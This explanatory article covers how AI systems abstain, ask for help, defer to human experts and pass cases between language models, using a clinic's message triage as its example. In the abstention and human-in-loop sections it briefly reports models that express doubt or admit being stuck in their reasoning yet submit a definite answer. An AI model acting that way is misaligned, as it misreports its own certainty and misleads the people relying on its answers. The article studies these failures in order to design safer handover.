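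The guarantee is an average over all cases, so, like accuracy, it can hide a failure on rare ones. If 2% of messages are urgent, sets that contain only "routine" satisfy a 90% guarantee but miss every urgent message. The clinic can get a separate guarantee for urgent messages by calibrating on those alone, if it has enough of them.

The average also includes the cases that the router sends away. With α at 10%, at most 10% of all sets will leave out the right answer, but all of those failures could be in single-member sets. If the assistant keeps half the messages, its selective risk could be as high as 20%.

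*Conformal risk control* extends the method to other kinds of harm. The designer chooses a loss that has an upper limit and never rises as the policy becomes more cautious. The method uses the calibration cases to choose a threshold at which the expected loss on a new case is at most α, again assuming exchangeability. For the clinic, the loss could be 1 when the assistant keeps an urgent message and calls it routine, and 0 otherwise. With α at 0.1%, the clinic should expect at most 10 such misses in 10,000 messages, although a particular month could have more. A limit this low requires at least 999 calibration messages, because the method adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. Selective risk can't be used as the loss because it can rise as the threshold rises.

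### Questions that have no answer

All these scores concern which answer is right, but some questions have no right answer as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog when the vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. However accurate a model's information about the drug is, it cannot calculate the dose because the owner has not given the dog's weight.

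Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions left out necessary facts or had an unclear intent, while others rested on a false premise, asked for an opinion, concerned recent events or had no known answer. Another language model judged whether each reply abstained, and was right on 88% of a sample that people checked. The tested models abstained on nearly all the questions in one set with no known answers, but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing patient details. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

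Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they came from and found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy but reduced abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that models answered unsolvable problems despite internal signs that the problems were unsolvable. A router could try to use such signs, but when Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, they wrongly flagged more answerable questions. Giving models a list of situations in which to abstain helped, with little loss of precision.

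Those models are now old, and newer ones do better on at least one of the tasks. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested models on 10,000 questions about short passages, but the passages answered only half of them. Frontier models from the Claude and Gemini families answered between 8.5% and 11.3% of the unanswerable questions. Open-weight models without extra training answered between 29% and 51%, and training on the task lowered that rate. A fact missing from a short passage is probably easier for a model to notice than a detail that a patient forgot to mention.

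Current models also differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer when they don't give a right one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calculates a net score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it answered 22% of questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and gave a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it did not get right. This implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered the rest. On the questions they answered fully, the selective risk was about 24% for Claude and 7% for Gemini. A service with experts available to take the remaining questions might choose Gemini as its first handler, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

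*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that one confidence threshold can't catch both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. In five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, detecting unanswerable questions required a different signal from detecting wrong answers. A router for patients' messages therefore needs a check for missing information as well as a confidence score.

Abstention rates also depend on what counts as abstaining. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), models without a search tool denied the premise of 32.4% of unanswerable questions. Counting those denials as abstentions would raise the rates of some model families far more than others.

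The mix of questions matters even more for a clinic. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used a sample from AbstentionBench in which 44.7% of the prompts were unanswerable. If a model abstained on 60% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones, about 91% of its abstentions on that sample would be justified. In a clinic where only 2% of messages were unanswerable, about 20% of its abstentions would be justified, and most of the messages passed to nurses would be ones the model could have handled.

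### Asking for help during a task

An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, may discover only halfway through that it lacks information it needs. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) test whether agents then ask for it. They built 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each. One task is to count the "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database, but "quick" is not defined. The agent can question a simulated colleague, which supplies a missing fact only if a question targets it.

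Trinh and colleagues score an agent by the harmonic mean of the share of gaps it asks about and the share of its questions that are relevant. This mean is low if either share is low, so it penalises both failing to ask and asking too many irrelevant questions. An agent that found four of five gaps by asking 50 questions would score only 14.5%.

With all the facts supplied, four models completed 86–91% of the database tasks and 67–85% of the programming tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for missing facts, they completed only 5–39% of the database tasks and 1–9% of the programming tasks. GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps in the database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%, but in many of its failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model with a reward for relevant questions and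 a penalty for irrelevant ones. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming.

Newer models have closed much of the gap. In the December 2026 ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3, against 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.7 for GPT-5.4. The scores appear to be completion rates. Opus 4.6 scored only about 24% in the original paper, so the test conditions have probably changed, and comparisons within the ranking are safer than comparisons with the paper. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. But an agent can't complete a task without resolving every gap in the task, so the best agents must now be asking about most of these gaps.

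Asking a person more often doesn't help if they have nothing to add. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a model and a person shared a maze, either could reach the target, and the model decided who moved. Three models that could solve the maze alone involved the person on about 80% of first moves when the person had the shorter route, and almost never otherwise. Command R, a weaker model, involved people regardless of their position. The four players wrote the paper, and the map showed the models exactly where each player stood, whereas an AI assistant in a clinic has no comparable information about what a nurse knows.

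The advantage is harder to see in ordinary work. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested four frontier models on 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts, in which an operator knew facts that the request left out. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan and 32–41% of similar facts that would not. The study also recorded sessions with 19 people. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Tests with simulated users may therefore make asking for help look more effective than it is with real people.

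## Training the router on records of human decisions

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can send a nurse the wrong messages, because it contains no information about what she does well.

Suppose a clinic gets 100 messages of type A and 100 of type B. The model is right on 70% of type A and 80% of type B, and its stated confidence matches those figures. The nurse is right on 60% of type A and 95% of type B.

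| Policy | Right on A | Right on B | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers everything | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Nurse takes type A | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Nurse takes type B | 70 | 95 | 165 |
| Nurse answers everything | 60 | 95 | 155 |

A router that defers the model's less confident answers sends the nurse the type A messages. The clinic then gets 140 messages right, fewer than with no router. The best policy sends her the messages on which the model is more confident, and finding that policy requires a record of how well she does on each type. The method called learning to defer trains the router on such records.

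### The optimal rule and a loss that recovers it

Let *h*(*x*) be the chance that the person is right on case *x*, and *p*(*x*) the chance that the model's likeliest answer is right. When all errors are equally bad and handovers cost nothing, the handover rule is to defer whenever

*h*(*x*) ≥ *p*(*x*)

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that this rule makes the fewest errors on average and looked for a way to learn it from data. Each training record holds a case, its right answer and the person's answer. One approach, used by Raghu and colleagues, is to train one model to answer the case and another to predict whether the person will be right. The router then compares the first model's confidence in its answer with the second model's confidence that the person will be right.

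Mozannar and Sontag train a single network to do both. A network that chooses among ten answers normally has ten outputs, and they add an eleventh for "defer". The network turns its outputs into shares that add up to one. It defers if the "defer" share is at least as large as the largest share for any answer. On each record, the training loss is

loss = −log *q*(right answer) − *c* × log *q*(defer)

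where *q* is the share that the network gives to an output, and *c* is 1 if the person was right on that record and 0 if not.

The first term is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, and it shrinks as the right answer's share grows. The second term applies only to records where the person was right, and it shrinks as the "defer" share grows. Where the person was wrong, a larger "defer" share only reduces the right answer's share, so training lowers the "defer" share.

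To see why minimising this loss recovers the optimal rule, take many type B messages that look alike to the network, each with two possible answers. The likelier answer is right 80% of the time, the other answer 20%, and the nurse 95%. The average loss is

−0.80 log *q*(first answer) − 0.20 log *q*(second answer) − 0.95 log *q*(defer)

When shares must add up to one, a sum like this is smallest if each share is proportional to its weight. The weights total 1.95, so the best shares are 0.41, 0.10 and 0.49, and the network defers. For type A, the weights are 0.70, 0.30 and 0.60, so the best shares are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the network answers. The network always divides the weights by their total, 1 + *h*(*x*), so the option most likely to be right gets the largest share.

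A loss with this property is called *consistent*. Consistency assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit any pattern. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), this loss and its early extensions to several experts do not guarantee that training will find a model that makes the whole system error-free, even if one of the chosen kind exists. This second guarantee matters for simpler models.

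The two-model approach is also consistent, so the argument for a single network depends on how the two compare when models and data are limited. A classifier too simple to fit every kind of case should concentrate on the kinds the person gets wrong. To encourage this, Mozannar and Sontag can give the first term less weight on records where the person was right. In 200 simulated problems with very simple models, removing the term altogether for those records made the system 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the two-model approach, while keeping it at full or half weight gave no advantage. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, the single network was about one point better with all the training data, but with only 2,000 training images it scored 70.1% against the two-model approach's 62.3%. On a set of offensive tweets, the two approaches did about equally well.

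The tweet experiment also showed that a router can make a system less fair than either of its parts. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English at a rate 22.6 percentage points higher than other harmless tweets. The gap was 3 points for a simulated moderator, but 44.9 points when the two-model router divided the tweets between them. The single network did not do significantly better, so operators concerned about such gaps have to measure them on the whole system.

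### Usable probabilities and more than one expert

A router that weighs harms and costs needs the nurse's actual chance of being right, not just whether it is higher than the model's. The Mozannar–Sontag network's estimate of that chance is the "defer" share divided by one minus the share. For type B, this gives 0.49 / 0.51, or about 95%. But the network doesn't force the share to stay below one half, and if imperfect training pushes it to 0.6, the estimate becomes 150%.

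With several experts, the optimal rule picks the one most likely to be right on the case and compares that person with the model. The natural extension of the loss has one "defer" output per expert. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, show that this loss gives more weight to cases that more experts got right. Each expert who was right adds a term, so a case that five nurses all got right influences training six times as strongly as one that they all got wrong. Adding nurses with identical skills can therefore leave the classifier badly trained, even though the best decision stays the same. An earlier remedy rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right, but this lowers the others' scores, and a specialist who is the best choice for a few rare cases may never get them.

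Montreuil and colleagues use a network that estimates the probability of each answer and has a separate yes-or-no output for whether each expert will be right. The estimate for each expert therefore always lies between 0 and 100%, and adding a nurse doesn't change the estimates for the other experts. On pictures of clothing, their training loss did better than the extended Mozannar–Sontag loss in all 36 matched comparisons.

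### The cost of expert records

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) object in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* that learning to defer requires many expert answers and ties the router to the people who gave them. If a nurse leaves, the clinic may have to collect new answers and train the router again. They offer a method that needs no training beyond that of the original model.

In one method, the model keeps a case if its conformal prediction set for that case has one member. Suppose a message about a rash produces a set containing eczema and ringworm. The router looks up each expert's past cases in which both the right answer and the expert's answer were in that set, then passes the message to the expert who was right most often. To add a new expert, the service only needs that person's answers to a set of past cases.

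In tests with pictures of skin lesions, the method used 840 answers per expert, while the learned routers used 8,000. On everyday photographs, it used 1,500 and they used 50,000. On the skin lesions, with two of the three underlying models, the method was more accurate than every learned router. On the photographs, it was about as accurate as the learned routers. Bary and colleagues found that learned routers become preferable when expert answers are plentiful.

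This saving can reduce accuracy, as the nurse example shows. The method uses records of the experts to choose among them, but whether it defers depends only on the size of the set. The model is less sure about type A, so any cut-off that sends type B to the nurse also sends her type A. The best this method can do is send her every case, which gives 155 right answers instead of 165. It suits a service whose experts are better than the model on most of the cases where the model is unsure.

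Another reply to the objection is to keep training the router, but on fewer human answers. Mozannar and Sontag trained a model on human labels for 5,000 photographs to predict human mistakes, then used its predictions to fill in 50,000 more records. Their method reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for the two-model approach. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) trains one model to predict the mistakes of many experts from a few examples of each person's work, so it can also handle newcomers. The model produced usable training records from as few as 20 examples per expert. As the number of examples grew, routers trained on these records quickly approached the accuracy of routers trained on complete records.

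That figure depends heavily on how simple the experts were. Each of the ten was a program that was always right on eight of ten kinds of picture and always wrong on the other two, so two examples of each kind are enough to learn everything about it. Learning where a nurse makes mistakes would take far more examples if those mistakes depend on how a patient words a message.

### When the model and the person know different things

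Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) argue in *To Ask or Not to Ask* that giving a case to either the model or the person alone wastes information when each has information the other lacks.

In their example, a patient has one of four equally likely diagnoses. The model sees the patient's vital signs, which narrow the four to two. A doctor hears the patient's history, which narrows the four to a different pair, with one diagnosis in common. Whichever of them gets the case has a 50% chance of being right, so no deferral rule can do better than that. Someone with both the vital signs and the history would always be right.

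Pugnana and colleagues propose *learning to ask*, in which the router decides when to request input from the expert, such as an opinion, a test result or a written note. A second model, trained with that kind of input, then makes the decision. If the expert can help with only a fixed share of cases, the best rule is to rank cases by expected gain, as Okati and colleagues do, but with the second model in place of the person. In tests, learning to ask did better than learning to defer when the expert supplied more than a bare answer.

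The example is extreme because the doctor never sees the vital signs. In most clinics, whoever takes over a case can see the model's input. A doctor who used both the signs and the history well would also reach 100% under ordinary deferral. The objection is stronger when the model's input is hard for a person to use, such as a subtle pattern across thousands of measurements. Learning to ask also requires past records of the expert's input in a form a model can use, and it leaves the final decision to a model, which some services would not accept.

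A third arrangement leaves the decision with a person and lets the router choose what information to send with the case. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) work out the best policy for this in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*. For each expert, the router finds the extra information, if any, that gives the lowest expected loss, counting both errors and the cost of obtaining the information. It then picks the expert whose expected loss is lowest with that information. A junior nurse who does worse than a senior colleague when neither has help may be the better choice if given the right guideline.

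Training such a router is harder than stating the rule. Multiplying a training loss for the choice of expert by one for the choice of information can make the router pick the wrong expert. Suppose the first expert has an expected loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has an expected loss of 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first expert without advice. One common version of the multiplied training loss scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two expected losses. The scores are 0.60 and 0.40, so the router picks the second expert, because the 0.90 counts against the first even though nobody would choose that option. The paper's method avoids this error, but it assumes that every training record includes every expert's unaided answer, which is easy to arrange with models but expensive with nurses.

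### CoDoC, an early medical test

Hospitals often already have the records needed to train a router, because they store each clinician's decision and later learn which patients were ill. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) used such records to build CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which they describe in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. Google employed most of the team and funded the study, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023.

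Regulators and manufacturers often prevent a hospital from changing a diagnostic model, so CoDoC leaves the model unchanged and adds a small router. For each past case, the router needs the model's confidence that disease is present, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient had the disease. At each level of confidence, it estimates whether the clinician or the model has done better, using a weight that sets how much a missed disease counts relative to a false alarm. It then defers to the clinician at the levels where the clinician has done better, typically in the middle of the range. In the nurse example, a router of this kind could learn that the nurse does better when the model is 80% confident, but it could not distinguish between two types of message for which the model has the same confidence.

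Only a few cases at any one level of confidence involve disease, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring levels. With large sets of past cases, smoothing gave almost the same results as searching directly for the best cut-offs, but with fewer than about 1,000 past cases, it gave better results on new cases.

The largest test used mammograms taken between 2012 and 2015 from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Doctors confirmed breast cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. Two radiologists had read each mammogram, with a third opinion where needed. For each mammogram, CoDoC uses either the model's answer or the radiologists' recorded decision. The table compares the radiologists' decisions with CoDoC's at two settings.

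| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

At the first setting, CoDoC would have cut the number of readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The headline result is 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply a drop of about a fifth, or roughly 200 fewer women called back needlessly. At the second setting, CoDoC would have found about 14 more cancers and produced about 250 more false positives. Dvijotham and colleagues call its specificity there "non-inferior", but their test allowed a drop of up to five percentage points, and a drop that large would more than double the false positives in screening.

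Some of the radiologists in the English test had not contributed to CoDoC's training. Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC with each of these readers and found that it improved on the reader's sensitivity, specificity or both in every case. This weakens the objection that a learned router works only with the people whose decisions it was trained on, at least for readers with similar training in one national programme.

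The results for tuberculosis were mixed. Using chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Dvijotham and colleagues combined radiologists with each of five commercial programs used to select people for sputum tests. For three programs, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points over the program alone, without a significant loss of sensitivity. It gave no improvement for the two most accurate programs. To test whether a better router could help, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten confidence bands and trained it on the test cases themselves. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely improved on the two programs, so no router using only their confidence scores could have done much better. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays for a router.

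All of this evidence is retrospective. The radiologists had read the mammograms years earlier, so none of them worked with cases that software had selected as difficult. In a Google DeepMind article, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (2023), Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work "purely theoretical" and say that none of it took place in real clinics.

Later researchers have applied the idea to other images. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring that remained accurate on patients from outside the original data and reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74–92%. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model at recognising early scarring, a difference that a router can use. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, a November 2026 review, still uses CoDoC as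 its example of dividing cases between clinicians and AI. It attributes slow adoption partly to hospital routines that are hard to change and to clinicians who have no time for another tool.

### Simulated experts and real ones

CoDoC's use of real clinicians' decisions is unusual. Mozannar and Sontag, Bary and colleagues, Ramgolam and colleagues, and Mou and colleagues (who study experts whose accuracy changes over time) together report 14 experiments, counting each data set as one. Twelve used simulated experts, and the other two used labels that ordinary people had given to tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. Alves and colleagues explain that large public data sets with several real experts are lacking, so most researchers simulate experts by taking an ordinary data set and adding errors to its correct answers. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) also had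 to reuse a few existing data sets.

A typical simulated expert is always right on some kinds of case and guesses on the rest, so the router only has to recognise the kind of case. The simulated expert's mistakes are also unrelated to what makes a case hard for the model. Real nurses and models may both make mistakes on the same vague messages, and routing between them would then help less.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) reports a test of a standard router on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read for 14 conditions, both with and without AI help. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of the decisions, the radiologists alone on 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help on 92.3%. The router, which chose between the AI and the unaided radiologists, scored 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. On two larger datasets, where the researchers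 simulated the AI's errors, the standard router beat both the AI and the radiologists by one to four points. The simulation could explain the better results, but so could the larger amount of training data, since Sun and colleagues suspect that 324 images were too few to train on.

They then added a third option, sending the image to a radiologist together with the AI's findings, which is close to the idea of choosing advice for each expert. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of decisions going to radiologists. The router decides separately for each condition, so a radiologist might still have to open most of the images. The study also pooled the radiologists into one average reader, so the router could not learn each radiologist's strengths.

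The best version of this router did equally well when given only the name of the condition. A hospital could get the same effect from a short table showing whether the AI, a radiologist or a radiologist with AI help has the best record for each condition. But AI help raised the radiologists' overall accuracy by less than half a point, so it is surprising that offering it selectively added more than five points. The result therefore needs repeating on a larger set of real readings.

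## Passing cases between language models

Records of human decisions are scarce, which limits routers that learn from them. The problem is much smaller when the router passes cases to another language model, because a designer can run both models on the same thousand messages in an afternoon and see where each one goes wrong.

### Before or after the first answer

A router can choose a model after reading only the patient's message, or it can wait for a cheap model's answer and judge that. Moslem and Kelleher call the first approach pre-generation routing. It typically works like this:

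1. Turn the message into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. For each available model, use past messages to estimate how well it would answer this one and at what price.
3. Subtract a weighted price from the estimated quality, and pick the model with the highest result.
4. Run only that model and send its answer.

A cascade waits for an answer:

1. Run the cheapest model and compute a confidence score for its answer.
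2. If the score is above that model's threshold, send the answer and stop.
3. Otherwise, run the next model and compare its score with its own threshold.
4. If the case reaches the last model, send that model's answer whatever its score.

The cascade has more information, because an answer can reveal a difficulty that the question hides. But it pays for the cheap model every time. Let *c*₁ be the price of the small model per message, *c*₂ the price of the large one, and *q* the share of messages that go to the large model. The average cost of a message is

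cascade: *c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂

pre-generation router: (1 − *q*) × *c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂

Suppose the small model costs 1 unit and the large one 10. Out of 1,000 messages, the small model gets 120 wrong. The large model gets 80 of those right and 40 wrong, and it gets another 20 messages wrong that the small model got right. Each router can send 250 messages to the large model. The cascade sends 55 of the 80 messages that only the large model gets right and 8 of the 20 that only the small model gets right. The pre-generation router, which has less information, sends 38 of the 80 and 6 of the 20.

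| Policy | Cost | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 1,000 | 120 |
| Pre-generation router | 3,250 | 88 |
| Cascade | 3,500 | 73 |
| Large model alone | 10,000 | 60 |

The cascade is cheaper than the large model alone as long as *q* is below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂, which is 90% here. If the large model cost only one and a half times as much as the small one, the limit would be 33%. Patients whose messages go to the large model also have to wait for both models to answer.

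### When a confidence threshold is enough

The cascade in the example escalates 90 of the small model's 120 errors, but the large model also gets 35 of those wrong. In *Signed Rescue Routing*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call it a rescue when the large model corrects the small model's error, and a harm when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. They prove that, for a fixed number of escalations, the best policy ranks cases by the chance of a rescue minus the chance of a harm. This is Okati and colleagues' ranking with a second model in place of the person. A designer estimates the two chances by training two small classifiers on messages that both models have answered. Escalating only the 80 errors that the large model would correct would leave 40 errors, fewer than the large model makes alone.

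*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* sets out a condition under which a plain threshold on the first model's confidence can do just as well. Ranking cases by the first model's chance of being right must give the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second model. This is true if the second model is almost always right, and often roughly true if it is a better generalist.

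A confidence threshold fails if the second model is a specialist. The same paper paired a general image classifier with a larger one trained on every available dog picture but only 2% or 4% of the other pictures. The threshold sent the dog specialist many pictures of other things, which it was bad at classifying. A small network that learned from both models' past results sent the specialist mainly dogs and did better. When the second model had trained on all the pictures, the network had little or no advantage over the threshold. With 8% of the other pictures, one version of the network fitted its training data well but did poorly on new images. A designer therefore needs to test a learned rule on new cases before preferring it to a threshold.

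A threshold also does badly when both models find the same cases hard. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, gives a formula for how much a confidence score improves accuracy over escalating the same number of cases at random, averaged over all escalation rates. For two models, the gain is

*a*₁(1 − *a*₁)(*A*₁ − ½) − *a*₂(1 − *a*₂)(*A*₂ − ½)

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two models' accuracies. *A*₁ is the AUROC of the score for the first model's answers, and *A*₂ is the AUROC of the same score for the second model's answers. In the example, the accuracies are 88% and 94%. If *A*₁ is 0.85 and the score is unrelated to the large model's errors (*A*₂ = 0.5), the average gain is 3.7 percentage points. If low confidence also picks out messages that the large model gets wrong (*A*₂ = 0.8), the gain falls to 2.0 points, although the score is just as good at finding the small model's errors.

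Bouchard tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks with nine confidence scores. Two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. With simulated scores that reflected only whether the current model was right, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks, but the benefit disappeared once the scores also reflected difficulty that the models shared.

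*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A designer therefore can't assume that a stronger model's second opinion is independent of the first model's answer.

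Passing cases between language models can still often reduce errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) combined a cheap model with GPT-6 on a test in which models judge other models' answers. GPT-6 was right on 60 of the cheap model's 75 errors, and the cheap model was right on 9 of GPT-6's 24. Both models were wrong on the other 15 cases, so choosing between them could not have fixed those errors.

### LLMRouterBench and the gap to the oracle

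Most papers on routing test their own method on their own choice of models and questions, so their results are hard to compare. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) compares ten routing methods on the same data, drawn from 21 datasets and 33 models. The paper reports over 400,000 instances, each being one model's answer to one question, though its own breakdown adds up to about 391,000. The benchmark has two parts, one with 20 small models of similar size and the other with 13 flagship models with very different prices.

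They compared each router with the single model that had the best average accuracy, and with an *oracle*, an imaginary router that picks a correct answer whenever any model gave one. They also calculated the score for using the best model on each dataset. The table shows average accuracy.

| | Small models | Flagship models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% | 53.5% |
| Best single model | 68.0% | 66.0% |
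| Best router | 71.9% | 68.6% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Oracle | 91.6% | 85.7% |

Four of the five routers for small models scored between 70.3% and 71.9%. The best of them, Avengers, sorts past questions into 64 groups by similarity and uses the models' records in each group, without training a neural network. Since the best routers come close to the score for choosing one model per dataset, they have probably learned to tell mathematics from medicine, but little about which medical questions a model will get wrong.

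Several routers did worse than the best single model, which was GPT-5 in the flagship part. FrugalGPT, a cascade that could pass questions from a cheaper model to GPT-5, scored 59.7% at a little under half of GPT-5's cost. OpenRouter's commercial router cost about 23% less than GPT-5 but scored only 49.7% on the nine datasets it could attempt. GPT-5, which OpenRouter could have chosen every time, scored 65.6% on the same nine. The flagship version of Avengers could match GPT-5's accuracy for 31.7% less money, so routing can save money without losing accuracy, but a buyer should ask how a router compares with the best single model.

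Much of the large gap to the oracle comes from questions that only a few models get right, according to Li and colleagues. On 410 questions that at most three of the small models answered correctly, Avengers picked a right answer 24.6% of the time, while choosing at random would have succeeded at most 15% of the time.

Some of that gap is luck, though, which no router can learn to predict. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the best small model scored 59% and the oracle 97%. If twenty models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared GPQA questions with and without answer options. Every model got some of the same questions wrong when the options were removed, which limits what any router can achieve, but there were almost no such questions when the options were given.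 The result without options is the better guide for a clinic, because patients' messages don't come with a list of possible answers.

### What a severe error weighs

A router could improve on all these scores without making anyone safer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, train a router with a typical target. For each message, the reward is

*w*₁ × quality − *w*₂ × price

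where quality runs from 0 to 1, and price is a fraction of a cap, with anything above the cap counting as 1. The operator sets the weights, which add up to one.

With equal weights and a cap of 10 cents, one wrong answer counts as much as 10 cents of computing. Training would therefore favour a router change that caused 18 more missed emergencies in every 100,000 messages if it saved more than $1.80 in computing on those messages. The operator can raise the weight on quality to 99%, which makes a wrong answer count as $9.90, but this applies equally to a wrong answer about parking. Average accuracy also counts all wrong answers equally. The 18 missed emergencies would lower it by less than 0.02 percentage points, far less than the differences between routers in LLMRouterBench.

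A router designed for safety needs a training target that weights each error by its harm, as the handover rule does. Suppose the small model has a 30% chance of getting a question about parking wrong and a 2% chance of mistaking a patient's sepsis for flu. A router that ranks messages by the chance of error escalates the parking question first. If the sepsis mistake is 1,000 times as bad, the expected harms are 0.3 for the parking question and 20 for the sepsis case, so the sepsis case should be escalated first. Training such a router is difficult because a thousand ordinary messages may not contain a single case of sepsis.

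### Ending with no answer or a person

The last model in an ordinary cascade always answers. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) let every model abstain by giving each one two confidence thresholds. A model answers if its confidence is above the upper threshold and passes the case to the next model if its confidence is between the two. If its confidence is below the lower threshold, the whole cascade stops without an answer, even if the large model hasn't run.

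Zellinger and colleagues compared early abstention with cascades in which only the last model could abstain. On average over six benchmarks, early abstention raised the abstention rate by 4.1% and cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%. Early abstention works because the small and large models struggle with the same questions, so very low confidence in the small model often predicts that the large one would abstain too. If declined messages go to a nurse, early abstention also gets them to her sooner. If nobody receives them, some patients lose an answer that the large model would have got right. The study's loss function adds the error rate, a weighted cost and a weighted abstention rate, so it penalizes declining a message about chest pain as much as declining one about parking.

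Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, put a human expert at the end of a cascade of language models. They set the penalty for calling the expert at a tenth of the penalty for an error, so under Chow's rule the expert should take any case where the model's answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Their tests simulated the expert by counting every case sent to one as correctly solved, which leaves out the expert's errors and the time spent waiting for a response.

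The cascade used Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, which were small even in 2025. In one version, the larger model checked the smaller one's answer by giving the probability of "yes" when asked whether it was correct, which takes less computation than writing a new answer. On two sets of school science questions, this raised the accuracy gained per unit of cost by 118% and 38%, compared with switching to the larger model. On two sets of medical exam questions, the changes were +6% and −4%, both within the margin of error. Stronger models would get more of the medical questions right, but the cascade would still need a confidence score that works on those questions.

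Suppose that in the earlier example a nurse takes the 50 escalated messages on which the large model is least confident. She gets 5 of them wrong, while the large model would get 25 wrong, so total errors fall from 73 to 53. But the small model made 30 of those 53 errors with high confidence, so neither the large model nor the nurse ever sees those messages. For safety, the confidence threshold for escalating messages from the small model therefore matters at least as much as the quality of the last stage.

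*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to limit the errors at each stage by dividing a total risk budget among the stages. Each stage's wrong answers are counted as a share of all messages. If a stage accepts 10 of 100 messages and gets 2 wrong, its error rate is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the cascade's total risk. The designer sets the thresholds on one set of cases and checks each stage on another. If any stage exceeds its part of the budget, the service switches to a fallback policy chosen in advance.

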